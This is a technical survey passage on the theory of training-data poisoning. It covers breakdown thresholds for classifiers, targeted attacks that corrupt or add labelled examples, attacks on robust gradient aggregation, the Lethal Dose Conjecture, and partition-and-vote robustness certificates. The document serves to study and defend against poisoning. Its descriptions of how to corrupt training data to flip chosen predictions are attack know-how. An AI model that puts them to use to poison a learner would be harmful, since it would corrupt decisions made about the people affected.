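Drawing a hypothesis at random according to its mistakes works directly for a class of m hypotheses. A larger t makes the learner more accurate, because the share of training mistakes made by the drawn hypothesis is, on average, at most (ln m)/t above the lowest in the class. But a larger t also makes the learner less stable. An adversary who changes ηn examples can change every L(h) by up to η, which changes the probability of drawing any hypothesis by a factor of at most e^(2tη). Chornomaz and colleagues set t = √((ln m)/η), which makes both the bound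 (ln m)/t and the exponent 2tη of order √(η ln m).

Most classes of interest are infinite, so this bound says nothing about them. The general learner first reduces the class to a finite list:

1. It splits the training set in half and draws about √(d/(4η)) random examples from one half.
2. It groups together all hypotheses that label these examples identically and keeps one from each group.
3. It draws one of the remaining hypotheses by its mistakes on the other half of the data.

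With d = 10 and η = 0.001%, the subsample has 500 examples. A class of VC dimension 10 can label 500 points in at most about 2 × 10²¹ ways. The logarithm of this number is about 49, which is small enough for the bound on finite classes to be useful. For every hypothesis in the original class, the list contains one that agrees with it on nearly all new examples, so some hypothesis on the list is almost as good as the best in the class.

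The adversary could ruin the list by corrupting the subsample, but the chance that these 500 examples include a corrupted one is at most about 1%, which is also the value of √(dη). The subsample has to be small to keep this chance low. A standard argument requires about d/ε² examples for a list accurate to within ε. When ε = √(dη), this is 1/η examples, which would include a corrupted one more often than not. Chornomaz and colleagues use a sharper argument that requires only about d/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

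The learner is proper, since it returns a hypothesis from the class. It is impractical in this form because listing 10²¹ hypotheses one by one would take far too long.

### The link to differential privacy

The method of drawing a hypothesis at random, with probabilities that depend on how many mistakes each one makes, comes from differential privacy, where it is called the exponential mechanism. A learner is differentially private with parameter κ if changing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^κ. This is meant to prevent anyone from inferring from the trained model whether the training data included a particular person's record. Because k changes can alter the probability by a factor of at most e^(kκ), privacy also limits what a poisoner can do.

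Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, bounded the effect of poisoning on a differentially private learner. Suppose such a learner, with κ = 0.01, misclassifies a target with probability 1% when trained on clean data. By their bound, changing 100 training examples can raise this probability to at most 2.7%, and the attacker needs at least 392 changes to reach 50%. In their experiments, attacks on two common types of private learner succeeded once the attacker could change enough examples, but did less damage than the bound allows.

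A learner can resist targeted poisoning without full privacy, as long as no single record has much influence on the prediction for any one applicant. Some simple classes can't be learned with full privacy. Dagan and Feldman (2019) point out in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions* that no finite number of examples is enough to learn cutoffs on a line privately, even though their VC dimension is d = 1. This applies to a bank that allows any income as a cutoff.

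Dagan and Feldman built a learner with this property from the same ingredients, a list based on a small subsample and a random draw by mistakes. Let a be its excess error on clean data, and let s be the most that one changed example can alter the probability of either answer. Up to logarithmic factors, their learner needs about

d/(sa) + d/a²

examples. They remark that such stability gives some protection against targeted poisoning but don't derive a rate. The rate follows in a few lines. With n examples and n large enough, s is about d/(na), so ηn changes alter the prediction by at most about ηd/a. The total excess error is then about a + ηd/a, which is smallest at a = √(ηd), where it equals 2√(ηd).

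The older method achieves stability by averaging models trained on separate parts of the data, which needs about d/(sa²) examples. The same calculation gives an excess error of order (ηd)^(1/3). At ηd = 0.000001, this is 1%, compared with 0.1% for √(ηd).

### When the adversary sees the random choices

So far the bank has kept its random choices secret. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that this secrecy is unnecessary, by turning any learner that relies on it into one that has the same guarantee when the adversary sees everything. One might have expected any randomized learner to fail in that case, since it is deterministic once its random choices are known.

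The new learner calculates the probability A that the old one would approve the applicant. It then draws a single random number r between 0 and 1 and approves if r is at most A. In the example with 101 records and p = 50%, the adversary can move A anywhere from about 42% to 58%. If r is below 42%, the bank approves the applicant regardless of what the adversary does, and if r is above 58%, it refuses. The adversary can change the outcome only when r is between the two. An applicant who would default therefore gets approved with probability 58%, the same as when the choices were secret. Knowing r doesn't help the adversary, because its best attack is always to push A as far as possible in the wrong direction.

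For each fixed value of r, the learner is deterministic and still has a weak point, at p = 50% for r = 0.5 and at about p = 56% for r = 0.9. The learner is safe on average because the distribution is fixed before r is drawn, and any one distribution is bad for only a small range of r. If someone could choose the distribution after learning r, this protection would disappear.

The new learner may have to be improper, meaning that the rule it produces need not belong to the class, because it compares r with a separate probability for every possible file. A bank whose rule must be a single straight line has to keep its random choices secret.

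### How much the square root costs

When dη = 0.01, the best achievable error is of order 1% in the realizable setting, while the best achievable excess error is of order 10% in the agnostic setting. With d = 10 and a million records, dη = 0.01 means 1,000 corrupted records. To reduce the agnostic excess error to order 1%, the number of corrupted records has to fall to 10.

These figures leave out the constants, which are large. The table shows what Chornomaz and colleagues' theorem guarantees about worst-case excess error.

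| dη | Order in the realizable setting | Order in the agnostic setting | Agnostic lower bound | Agnostic upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 0.28% | above 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.028% | above 100% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.0028% | 53% |

The upper bound falls below 100% only when dη is less than about 0.000004. With d = 10 and a single corrupted record, the bank would need about 2.3 million records for the theorem to guarantee anything. The theorem shows how the excess error grows with dη, but the bank couldn't use it to set a poisoning budget.

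The square root also depends on how noisy the data are. In the hard examples, the best rule is wrong about 40% to 50% of the time. Suppose instead that the noisy groups together make up only a share w of applicants and everyone else is predictable, so that OPT is at most w/2. The adversary can then corrupt a share of about dη/w of the target's group, and the same argument gives an excess error of order w × √(dη/w), or √(wdη). With w = 2% and dη = 0.01, this is 1.4%, much closer to the 1% of the realizable case than to the 10% given by √(dη). This is only a lower bound, and the theorems above don't establish whether a learner can match it. But when OPT is small compared with √(dη), the deterministic vote has the better rate, because its error is at most a constant times OPT plus a constant times dη.

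## Under which assumptions does the threshold stop depending on dimension?

For linear rules, if all the clean data lie well away from the boundary, the fraction of corrupted examples a learner can tolerate depends on the width of the margin and not on the number of features. If the data are spread evenly over all directions, the threshold still depends on the VC dimension d, but it scales as 1/√d rather than 1/d. If the adversary has to label its examples truthfully, some classes have no breakdown threshold, because a suitable learner withstands any number of added examples.

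### Clean sample size sets a floor

Suppose a learner needs m clean examples to reach an expected error of ε. Partition and vote can give each model m examples as long as the adversary corrupts at most a fraction 1/(7m) of the data. The lemma of Hanneke and colleagues then bounds the vote's risk by 6ε, so the breakdown threshold at error level 6ε is at least 1/(7m). For example, if 1,000 clean examples give an expected error of 1%, an adversary who wants a risk above 6% must corrupt more than one example in 7,000.

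The lemma applies to each distribution separately, and the VC dimension d affects the threshold only through m. On the worst distribution, m is about d/ε, which gives the usual threshold of order ε/d. If an assumption keeps m from growing with d, the threshold no longer falls as d increases.

The fraction 1/(7m) is only a lower bound, though. A class can be slow to learn from clean data and still be hard to poison, as in this example, which is not from the literature. Suppose a loan application has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each hypothesis selects some of the questions and approves applicants who answer yes to an odd number of them. This class has d = 1,000, and a learner needs about 1,000 clean records to identify the true hypothesis, because each record rules out at most half of the candidates.

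But if every set of answers is equally likely, any two of these hypotheses disagree on exactly half of all applicants, so given enough data, a wrong hypothesis mislabels about half of the clean records. The adversary has to corrupt about a quarter of the records before a wrong hypothesis fits them as well as the true one does. Below that, the true hypothesis makes the fewest mistakes, whoever the target is. The attack on rare occupations worked with tiny budgets because some wrong hypotheses in that case differed from the true one on only one small group.

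### Linear rules with a margin

We write each label y as +1 or −1 and assume the bank's rule depends on the sign of w·x, where x is the list of numbers in an applicant's file and w is a list of weights. The clean data have margin γ if some w of length 1 satisfies y(w·x) ≥ γ for every clean example. We call this vector u and write R for the greatest length of any clean x.

The perceptron, a very old learning algorithm, goes through the examples one at a time. It starts with w = 0 and predicts each label from the sign of w·x. After a mistake, it replaces w with w + yx. Each mistake raises w·u by at least γ. It raises the squared length of w by at most R², because y(w·x) is at most zero whenever the prediction is wrong. After k mistakes we have

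kγ ≤ w·u ≤ (length of w) ≤ R√k,

so k is at most (R/γ)². The number of features appears nowhere in this argument.

The perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes on m + 1 clean examples. If it stops after a random number of examples from 0 to m and uses its current w on a new applicant, its expected error is therefore at most (R/γ)²/(m + 1). The support vector machine has the same bound for boundaries through the origin.

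Hanneke and colleagues do not state a poisoning bound for data with a margin, but one follows directly from their lemma. With about 1/(7η) examples in each part, the clean error is at most 7η(R/γ)², so the adversarial risk of the vote is at most

42η(R/γ)².

The adversary's examples needn't respect the margin or the radius, because the proof gives up every part that the adversary touches. (If the boundary misses the origin, the bank can add a constant feature to every file, which multiplies (R/γ)² by at most four.)

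Suppose R/γ = 10 and the bank has a million records. The bound guarantees a risk below 1% for up to two corrupted records, or six if the learner uses 4b parts. Both limits are the same for 100 features as for 100 million. With 50 features, the earlier bound of 42ηd is tighter, since 50 is less than (R/γ)² = 100.

No learner can do much better, because a set of points can still be shattered under a margin requirement. If k points lie at distance R from the origin along perpendicular axes, then for any labelling, the vector with entries ±1/√k that match the labels separates them with margin R/√k. So about (R/γ)² points can take every labelling with margin γ, provided the space has that many dimensions. The attack on rare groups works on any shattered set, so it forces a risk of order η(R/γ)² on every learner, with (R/γ)² replacing the dimension.

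A margin in the data protects only a learner that uses it. The two circles that Gao and colleagues used against halfspaces have radius 1 and lie at heights 1 and −1, so the data have margin 1 and R² = 2. This margin is very wide, yet the attack still defeats any accurate PAC learner, because such a learner must also do well when the true plane passes very close to the data. A vote among perceptrons does use the margin, and its risk on the same circles is at most 84η.

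The argument also holds only if nearly all the clean data respect the margin. If the base learner has a clean error of 5% because some borrowers are unpredictable, the lemma guarantees only that the risk is at most 30%.

### A constant noise rate, without a target

A margin together with a well-behaved distribution can make the tolerable rate of untargeted noise a constant. Without such assumptions, no learner with fixed labels can tolerate a malicious noise rate above ε/(1 + ε), because the adversary can obscure the label of a single point that makes up a share ε of the population.

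Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, rules out such isolated points by assuming a margin and inputs drawn from a mixture of at most 64 log-concave distributions, a family that includes Gaussians. His polynomial-time algorithm reaches any error ε below 2/3 at every noise rate up to 2⁻³², or only about one example in four billion. This limit does not depend on ε or the number of features. Earlier efficient algorithms tolerated noise rates proportional to ε or to the margin.

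The algorithm first weights the examples so that the weighted data do not spread too far in any direction, which limits how much the corrupted examples can influence the boundary. It then minimises the weighted hinge loss. The assumption about the distribution ensures that almost every new point has many clean examples at about the same distance from any given boundary. If the learner's boundary put the new point on the wrong side, the combined influence of those clean examples would move the boundary back.

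Shen made little effort to optimise the constants, and the theorem is far from practical. For d = 100, an error of 1% and a failure probability of 1%, it requires about 840 billion examples, of which about 195 may be corrupted.

The theorem doesn't automatically apply to targeted attacks, because a targeted adversary may be able to move the small region where the learner errs onto the target.

### Data spread evenly over a sphere

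Gao and colleagues worked out how far this region can move for halfspaces through the origin when the data are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions. Their learner picks the halfspace with the fewest mistakes. The same result holds for Gaussian data with equal spread in every direction, since a halfspace through the origin classifies x only by its direction.

An adversary with budget ηn can make this learner choose a wrong halfspace only if that halfspace disagrees with the truth on at most about 2η of the population. A halfspace tilted by an angle θ disagrees with the truth on a share θ/π. The adversary can therefore tilt the boundary by at most about 2πη, and it can reach only test points within that angle of the true boundary. For large n, these points make up a share of at most

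2√(2π) · η√d, or about 5η√d.

The factor √d comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Most of the surface lies within about 1/√d of any equator, so a small tilt is enough to reach a typical point. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.1%, the bound is 50%, and a direct calculation shows that the adversary can reach about 47% of test points.

With d = 10,000, this learner can tolerate about one corrupted example in 50,000 while keeping the risk at 1%. On the worst distribution for a class with the same d, the attack on rare groups needs only about one corrupted example in a million. The uniform distribution makes much more corruption tolerable, but the tolerable fraction still shrinks towards zero as d grows.

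Gao and colleagues also proved that an adversary who flips a fraction c/√d of the labels can defeat any proper PAC learner if c is large enough. For c = 20 and enough data, at least 99% of test examples are open to attack. In a million dimensions, that means flipping 2% of the labels. The adversary rotates the boundary until it reaches the target, rotates it by the same angle again, and flips every label between the old boundary and the new one. A halfspace that still classified the target correctly would be wrong on at least half of the flipped region, which is too much error for an accurate learner. The theorem does not cover improper learners.

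*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) gives a polynomial-time method for log-concave data with equal spread in every direction, under malicious noise. This method avoids the slow search for the halfspace with the fewest mistakes. The learner finds a boundary close to the true one despite the noise, then certifies a prediction only if every other boundary that is about as close classifies the point the same way.

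The same reasoning explains several of the earlier cases. In each, the adversary can move the learner only to a hypothesis that disagrees with the truth on about 2η of the population, and the targeted risk is the share of the population that at least one such hypothesis gets wrong. That share is 4η for income cutoffs, about 5η√d for the sphere, and the whole population for the two circles.

### Regression with many parameters

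The scale 1/√d also appears in an attack on training methods designed to resist poisoning. Gradient descent computes one gradient per training example and updates the model using their average. A common defence replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Another shortens long gradients before averaging them.

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) considers a linear model with D parameters, trained on H honest examples and P poisoned ones. It proves that both defences can fail completely once P/H is at least 13/√D. The adversary can then make any model a stationary point, where training stops if it gets there. The theorem assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, that D is at least 1,024 and that H is at least 6,272 · D ln D.

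To attack linear regression with the geometric median, the adversary draws inputs that look just like honest ones and labels them with the predictions of the model it wants. At that model, all the poisoned gradients are zero, so zero is the geometric median as long as the honest gradients, each rescaled to length 1, add up to a vector no longer than P. In high dimensions, the honest gradients point in almost perpendicular directions and largely cancel. Hoang shows that the average of the rescaled gradients has expected length at most 12/√D, so their sum has length at most about 13H/√D.

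The attack works on models with at least 1.69 million parameters if there is one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones. The theorem does not establish that training from an ordinary starting point would reach the adversary's model.

Hoang also states the theorem for logistic regression, but the case of shortened gradients is doubtful there because the argument relies on a lemma that a single example can produce any gradient. Lu, Kamath and Yu found that in logistic regression an example can push back along the direction of the model's weights by at most about 0.28, so the lemma can't hold in general.

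The attack exploits these particular training methods. In classification, if some linear rule is perfect and there is enough data, a learner that picks the linear rule with the fewest mistakes has an untargeted error of at most about 2η, however many parameters the rule has. Hoang recommends that people who have to use gradient descent train on fewer features. In his experiments with synthetic data and pictures of digits and clothes, extra features let the model fit more complicated patterns but also gave the adversary more to exploit.

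### Any number of true examples

An adversary who may add only correctly labelled examples can be harmless even with an unlimited budget. An example is the bank that approves anyone whose income is at least the lowest among past borrowers who repaid. One false record was enough to make this rule fail. But a true record of a repaid loan can only lower the cutoff towards the true one, and a true record of a default leaves it unchanged. So no number of true records can make the bank misjudge an applicant it would otherwise have judged correctly.

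Blum and colleagues generalised this to every class with d = 1. Given 2 ln(1/δ)/ε clean examples, their learner keeps the attackable share of test examples below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 1%, that is about 920 clean examples, however many the adversary adds.

The same idea protects intersection-closed classes. In such a class, for any two hypotheses there is a third that approves exactly the applicants whom both approve. For example, the bank might approve people whose income and debt each lie within some range, so that every hypothesis is a rectangle. The learner picks the smallest rectangle that contains every borrower who repaid. True examples can only make this rectangle grow towards the true one. It needs

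(21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/ε

clean examples, or about 17,500 for rectangles, where d = 4, with ε = δ = 1%. The VC dimension affects how much clean data the bank needs, but there is no breakdown threshold.

For classes with a finite star number, every learner that fits its training data is safe. The star number s is the size of the largest set of points where, for some hypothesis h and each point in the set, another hypothesis in the class disagrees with h on that point and agrees with it on the rest. Income cutoffs have s = 2, because a cutoff between two neighbouring applicants can move past either one, but can't reach a third without passing one of them. If s is finite, all the hypotheses that fit enough clean data agree on almost the whole population. Adding true examples can only eliminate some of these hypotheses, so it can't create new disagreements. The required number of clean examples is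 the same as above, with s in place of d.

In other classes the choice of learner matters a great deal. Suppose the bank approves applicants whose income lies in a single interval, and every applicant would in fact default. A learner that approves the longest gap between recorded defaults has a small error, because with many records every gap is short. But an adversary can add correctly labeled defaults everywhere except in the gap around the target's income, until that gap is the longest. This attack works against any applicant whose exact income is not on record. A learner that picks the shortest interval containing all repaid loans, or no interval if there are none, is safe.

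Sometimes only an improper learner is safe. Suppose every rule in the class approves exactly one of 1,000 occupations, and nobody in the training population has the occupation that the correct rule approves. To attack a beekeeper when the records contain no beekeepers, the adversary adds true defaults for every other occupation except the approved one. A proper learner that fits the data must then choose between beekeeping and the approved occupation, with no way to tell which is right. Blum and colleagues show that such learners have an expected attackable share of at least 1/4 with up to 499 training examples. A bank that refuses every occupation until it has seen somebody in it repay never makes a mistake here, but its rule is outside the class because it approves no occupation.

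### Linear rules against unlimited true examples

Linear rules have no such protection if the data can lie right up to the boundary. Blum and colleagues' lower bound for limited budgets uses circles on the surface of a ball. Each circle is where a plane cuts the surface, so the same attack works on linear rules in three dimensions. The attack needs one added example for each clean one on the circle. An unlimited budget always allows this, so every learner is wrong about the target half the time, however large n is. Blum and colleagues extend the result to any space with at least two dimensions.

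With a margin, protection becomes possible but can require an enormous amount of data. The general learner covers the space with balls too small to contain clean examples of both labels, and predicts each point's label from the training examples in its ball. In k dimensions, it needs about (R/γ)^k/ε clean examples, ignoring smaller factors. With R/γ = 10 and ten dimensions, that is ten billion divided by ε.

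Exponential growth is unavoidable for more than 256 dimensions. Even when the margin is about a sixteenth of the radius, every learner needs at least

e^((k−1)/128)/(192ε)

clean examples on some distribution. For about 2,560 features and ε = 1%, this is roughly 250 million. The lower bound does not depend on the margin, and the gap between it and the upper bound is huge. In the plane, Blum and colleagues found a learner whose sample size grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of R/γ.

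The support vector machine needs an exponential amount of data even if the adversary can add only one correctly labeled example. It places its boundary midway between the nearest examples of the two classes. In the hard case, positive examples are rare and spread over half of a high-dimensional sphere, so a typical test point is far from all of them. The adversary adds one correctly labeled negative example just across the boundary from the target. The target is now closer to this example than to any positive one, so the machine misclassifies it. With 2,560 features and the same margin, the attackable share can exceed 1% for training sets of up to about 63 million examples.

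A vote over only seven parts defends against this attack, since b = 1. After adding a constant feature, the earlier margin bound gives a risk of at most about 21,600/n for any number of features, which falls below 1% at about 2.2 million examples. So learners in general need exponentially many examples because the attacker's budget is unlimited, while the support vector machine already needs them when the budget is one.

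### True examples from an adversary without a target

An adversary who doesn't know the test example can do very little harm by adding correctly labelled examples, even against linear rules without a margin. Larsen and colleagues call this adversary monotone. It sees the clean sample and can add as many correctly labelled examples as it likes. *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (2026) points out that it may also repeat examples and use inputs that never occur in the clean distribution.

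Larsen and colleagues proved that any learner whose hypothesis fits all the training data still has an expected error of order

d log(n/d)/n,

whatever the adversary adds. The hypothesis must fit the n clean examples along with the others, and standard theory bounds the error of every hypothesis that fits n clean examples. This is the best bound such learners have in general even without an adversary. For straight lines in the plane and 10,000 clean records, it is about 0.24%, up to a constant.

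However, the adversary can remove the advantage of more refined learners. The one-inclusion graph algorithm can end up with a constant error, as noted earlier. Three learners that take majority votes also achieve the optimal rate d/n on clean data, but a constant number of added examples can return each of them to the slower rate d log(n/d)/n on some distribution. Their analysis relies on separate parts of the data being independent, which the added examples can prevent. If the monotone adversary must choose its examples before seeing the clean ones, the one-inclusion graph algorithm keeps its optimal rate. Larsen and colleagues asked whether some learner can always avoid the logarithmic factor, and Mehrotra took up the problem later in 2026.

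### Why bagging is not partition and vote

Bagging trains each model on a random resample of the data and takes a majority vote. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that bagging can protect against a different kind of attack, in which the adversary alters the test example and leaves the training data alone. If each model fits its resample along with all the permitted alterations, the vote has an error of order d/n, so the sample size needed grows linearly with d. The best previous bound on the sample size was exponential in d. The number of models must grow with the dual VC dimension, which can be exponential in d.

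The theorem gives no protection against poisoned training data, and the algorithm can be easy to poison. Each resample draws t examples with replacement from the first t examples of the training set, where t is at least n/4. Any record in the first quarter of the data therefore appears in about 63% of the resamples. If each model approves applicants at or above the lowest repaid income in its resample, one false record is enough to change the majority vote. Partition and vote avoids this because each record belongs to at most one part.

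### The assumptions side by side

The table gives thresholds up to constant and logarithmic factors, where ε is the error level. The rows that add no assumptions restate the general results of Hanneke and colleagues and of Chornomaz and colleagues.

| Assumption | Adversary | Threshold | Dependence on d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some hypothesis is perfect | Replaces examples, knows the target | ε/d | 1/d |
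| None (ε is excess error) | Replaces examples, knows the target | ε²/d | 1/d |
| Linear rule with margin γ and radius R | Replaces examples, knows the target | ε(γ/R)² | None once d exceeds (R/γ)² |
| Odd-number-of-yes rules, all answers equally likely | Replaces examples, knows the target | 1/4 | None |
| Halfspaces, uniform on a sphere, fewest mistakes | Replaces examples, knows the target | ε/√d | 1/√d |
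| Halfspaces, margin and log-concave mixture | Malicious noise, no target | At least 2⁻³² | None |
| Linear regression, geometric median or shortened gradients | Adds examples to install a chosen model | At most about 13/√d | 1/√d |
| d = 1, intersection-closed or finite star number | Adds any number of true examples, knows the target | No threshold | At most in the clean sample size |
| Linear rules without a margin | Adds any number of true examples, knows the target | No protection possible | Holds from two dimensions up |
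| Linear rules with a margin | Adds any number of true examples, knows the target | No threshold | Clean sample size exponential in d |
| Any class of finite VC dimension | Adds any number of true examples, no target | No threshold | Only in the clean sample size |

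## How many corrupted examples can one particular prediction withstand?

The thresholds so far describe whole populations of test examples, but a bank may want to know how safe its decision about one applicant is. If the bank uses partition and vote, it can calculate how many corrupted examples the decision is guaranteed to withstand, which is about half the winning answer's lead in votes. The true limit can be far larger and is often hard to compute. A 2022 conjecture relates this limit to the number of clean examples the prediction needs. The conjecture agrees with the worst-case theorems, but it is false in general.

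### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Suppose the most efficient learner needs m clean examples to predict a given test point reliably. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that about n/m corrupted examples in a training set of size n are enough to make any learner's prediction for that point unreliable. For example, if 1,000 clean records are enough to judge an applicant, an adversary would need to corrupt about 1,000 records in a training set of a million.

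The conjecture covers only "plausible" learners, which excludes one that happens to give the right answer without looking at the data. Let y be the most likely label of the test point x, and let m be the smallest training set size at which some plausible learner predicts y with at least a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that for every plausible learner and every training set size n, an adversary who knows the distribution of the clean data can reduce the probability of y to that of a random guess with on the order of n/m changes on average. Each insertion or removal is one change, so replacing an example counts as two.

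The conjecture concerns a single test point, so it allows some predictions to be much safer than others. Wang and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8, so it should be harder to poison.

The worst-case thresholds follow the same pattern. In the realizable setting, reaching error ε takes about d/ε clean examples, so the conjecture gives a threshold of order η = ε/d, which matches the known rate ε = dη. In the agnostic setting, it takes on the order of d/ε² clean examples, so the conjecture gives the known threshold of ε²/d, up to logarithmic factors.

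### Telling two distributions apart

The main argument for the conjecture compares two distributions of records, U and V, that have different correct predictions for the same applicant. Suppose beekeepers are 1% of applicants, and U and V differ only in that all beekeepers repay under U and all default under V. The total variation distance δ between U and V, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, is then 1%.

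We can draw records from U and V in pairs, using the same applicant for both. The two records in a pair differ only if the applicant is a beekeeper, which happens with probability δ. The chance that at least one of m pairs differs is at most mδ. A learner whose answers on U and V differ with probability at least τ therefore needs at least τ/δ clean records.

The adversary can use the same pairing to replace each of n records from U with its partner from V, which changes δn records on average. The result has exactly the distribution of a clean sample from V, so no learner can detect the change. The same δ therefore sets both the minimum amount of clean data a learner needs and the maximum amount of poison it can withstand, and these two amounts are inversely proportional.

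This doesn't yet prove the conjecture, because τ/δ is only a lower bound on the clean data needed. If the learner needs far more than that, n/m is far smaller than δn, and the argument doesn't show that so few corrupted examples are enough.

### Where the conjecture holds, and where it fails

Wang and colleagues analyzed three kinds of task. In the first, which they call bijection uncovering, the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into c groups and only has to learn which label goes with each group. To do this, it needs a number of clean examples proportional to c. The adversary picks two labels and swaps them throughout the training set, which changes a fraction 2/c of the examples on average. With 100 groups, that is 2% of the data, and the corrupted set looks just like a clean set with those two labels reversed.

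In instance memorization, the label of one input gives no information about any other, as with the bank's occupations. With M equally common inputs, a learner needs on the order of M examples to see the one it will be asked about. The adversary can remove every copy of that input by removing a fraction 1/M of the data. In both tasks the clean and poisoned numbers match up to constants, so the conjecture holds.

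The third task has c classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread in every direction. The best prediction for a target is the class with the nearest centre. The adversary moves the second-nearest class closer until its centre is the nearest. The number of examples this takes depends on how much farther away that centre was than the nearest one. If the difference is 0.1 standard deviations, the adversary has to change about 4% of that class, or 2% of the data when there are two classes. The number of features doesn't matter, because the centre only has to move along the straight line towards the target.

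But the Gaussian result is weaker evidence than the other two. It shows that a learner needs at least on the order of 50 clean examples here, but gives no matching upper bound. Telling apart two Gaussians whose centres differ by 0.1 standard deviations with 90% reliability takes about 660 samples, and more features could raise that number. Two classes therefore need at least about 1,300 training examples, so the conjecture predicts that corrupting about 0.1% of the data is enough, while the proved attack corrupts 2%. This gap grows without limit as the centres get closer.

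The bank that approves applicants with an odd number of yes answers to selected questions is a counterexample to the general statement. With 1,000 questions, a learner needs about 1,000 clean records even to make a single prediction. The conjecture therefore implies that corrupting about 1,000 records in a million is enough for the attack, up to a constant factor. But a learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes withstands the corruption of nearly a quarter of the records, or about 240,000. With more questions and enough data, the fraction implied by the conjecture keeps falling while the fraction this learner withstands stays near a quarter, so no constant makes the conjecture correct. Excluding this learner as implausible would be arbitrary, because it has no built-in preference for any rule.

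Any two of these rules are easy to tell apart, but the bank needs 1,000 records because it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules to choose from. The argument with U and V compares only two distributions at a time, so it doesn't account for the data needed to choose among so many rules.

No published work appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture in general. It may still hold for a natural family of tasks, such as those where a learner needs the clean data mainly to see rare cases. The opposite direction holds, because a learner that uses partition and vote can always withstand at least on the order of n/m changes.

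### Turning a vote into a certificate

Suppose a bank has split its records into 250 parts and trained one model on each. For one applicant, 180 models vote to approve and 70 to refuse. Corrupting one part can change at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 110 by two. After 55 such changes, the vote is tied at 125 each. The decision therefore withstands 55 corrupted parts if ties go to approval, and 54 if they go to refusal.

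In general, if the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the certificate is

⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With more than two possible answers, the losing votes may be divided. If 180 models choose one answer, 40 another and 30 a third, the certificate is 70 or 69. It can never exceed half the number of parts.

The number of training examples this covers depends on how the bank assigns records to parts. If each record has a fixed place, replacing one affects only one part. If the bank assigns records by a hash of their content, a replacement can remove a record from one part and add one to another. Each replacement then counts as two changes, so a certificate of 54 covers 27 replacements.

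The certificate requires no assumption about the population or the adversary's method, and the training set doesn't have to be clean. If the bank computes a certificate of 54 from records that already contain 30 corrupted parts, the original records would have led to the same decision.

Certificates also limit the adversarial risk averaged over a test set. Certified accuracy at budget b is the share of test examples that the vote classifies correctly and whose certificate is at least b. If this is 60%, the vote is wrong on at most 40% of the test set under any attack with budget b.

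### Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation

Levine and Feizi introduced this kind of certificate for neural networks in 2020, under the name Deep Partition Aggregation. A hash function assigns each training example to one part, and training is deterministic, so an unchanged part always produces the same model. For attacks that only flip labels, they use a stronger version that forms the parts without using the labels and in which every model can use features learned from all the unlabelled images.

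Splitting the data into more parts allows larger certificates, but each model has less data and the votes become less reliable. Finite Aggregation, which Wang and colleagues introduced earlier in 2022, lets the models share data. For example, the learner can split the data into 1,000 parts and train 1,000 models on four parts each, so that each part goes to four models. Each model then has as much data as it would with 250 separate parts. One corrupted example can reach four of the 1,000 models, the same share as one in 250. But some of those four may already vote for the answer the adversary wants, and the certificate accounts for the fact that corrupting them gains nothing.

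Wang and colleagues reasoned from the conjecture that a learner needing half as much data should make partition and vote about twice as robust. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. They trained the models with stronger data augmentation, which shows a network randomly altered copies of each picture. On CIFAR-10, the new models needed half as much data as the old ones to reach about the same accuracy. On GTSRB, they needed a quarter to a third as much.

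Wang and colleagues then increased the number of parts until the individual models were again about as accurate as the originals. At similar certified accuracy, the vote could withstand roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs. Augmentation may not explain the whole increase, because they also used smaller batches and a lower learning rate, and trained for three to five times as many passes through the data.

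The certificates come directly from the votes, so the gain holds whether or not the conjecture is true. Even so, accurate networks aren't necessarily safe on their own. Gao and colleagues observed that more accurate methods, such as convolutional networks, were more vulnerable to targeted poisoning, perhaps because they fit the training data more closely.

### Certified robustness on images and graphs since 2025

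According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026), partition-based methods still give the best general certificates for images. The paper's benchmark is Levine and Feizi's result on CIFAR-10, where splitting the training set into 1,000 parts gives a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flipped labels. Those 392 labels are about 0.8% of the 50,000 in the training set, and 1,000 parts could certify a prediction against at most 500 flipped labels.

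The method needs enough data to divide. Gosch and colleagues studied graphs, where the task may be to classify research papers by their text and citations when only some papers are labelled. On one standard graph with seven classes, splitting the labelled papers into 281 parts leaves an average of four in each. Even with 80 parts, the vote's accuracy is about 40%, compared with 79% for a single network trained on all the labels. Splitting the links causes a similar problem, because with more than 50 parts, each part has almost no links left.

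Gosch and colleagues fill the gaps by having each model predict additional labels or links from its own part. A corrupted label can affect only the predictions made from the part it belongs to, so the certificate remains valid. They report large improvements in certified robustness on several graph datasets.

### Counting the flips that each model can withstand

The usual certificate assumes that one corrupted example can change a model's vote, however many examples the model was trained on. This is often very pessimistic. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and the runner-up would win a tie. The adversary has to switch three votes to the runner-up, so the usual certificate guarantees the prediction against only two corrupted examples. If switching each model's vote takes at least 50 label flips, the prediction withstands 149 flips.

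In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) compute certificates of this kind. They first find how many label flips it takes to change each model's answer, then which combination of models an adversary could change with the fewest flips in total to alter the ensemble's prediction. The second step is a form of the knapsack problem that a computer can solve quickly at this size.

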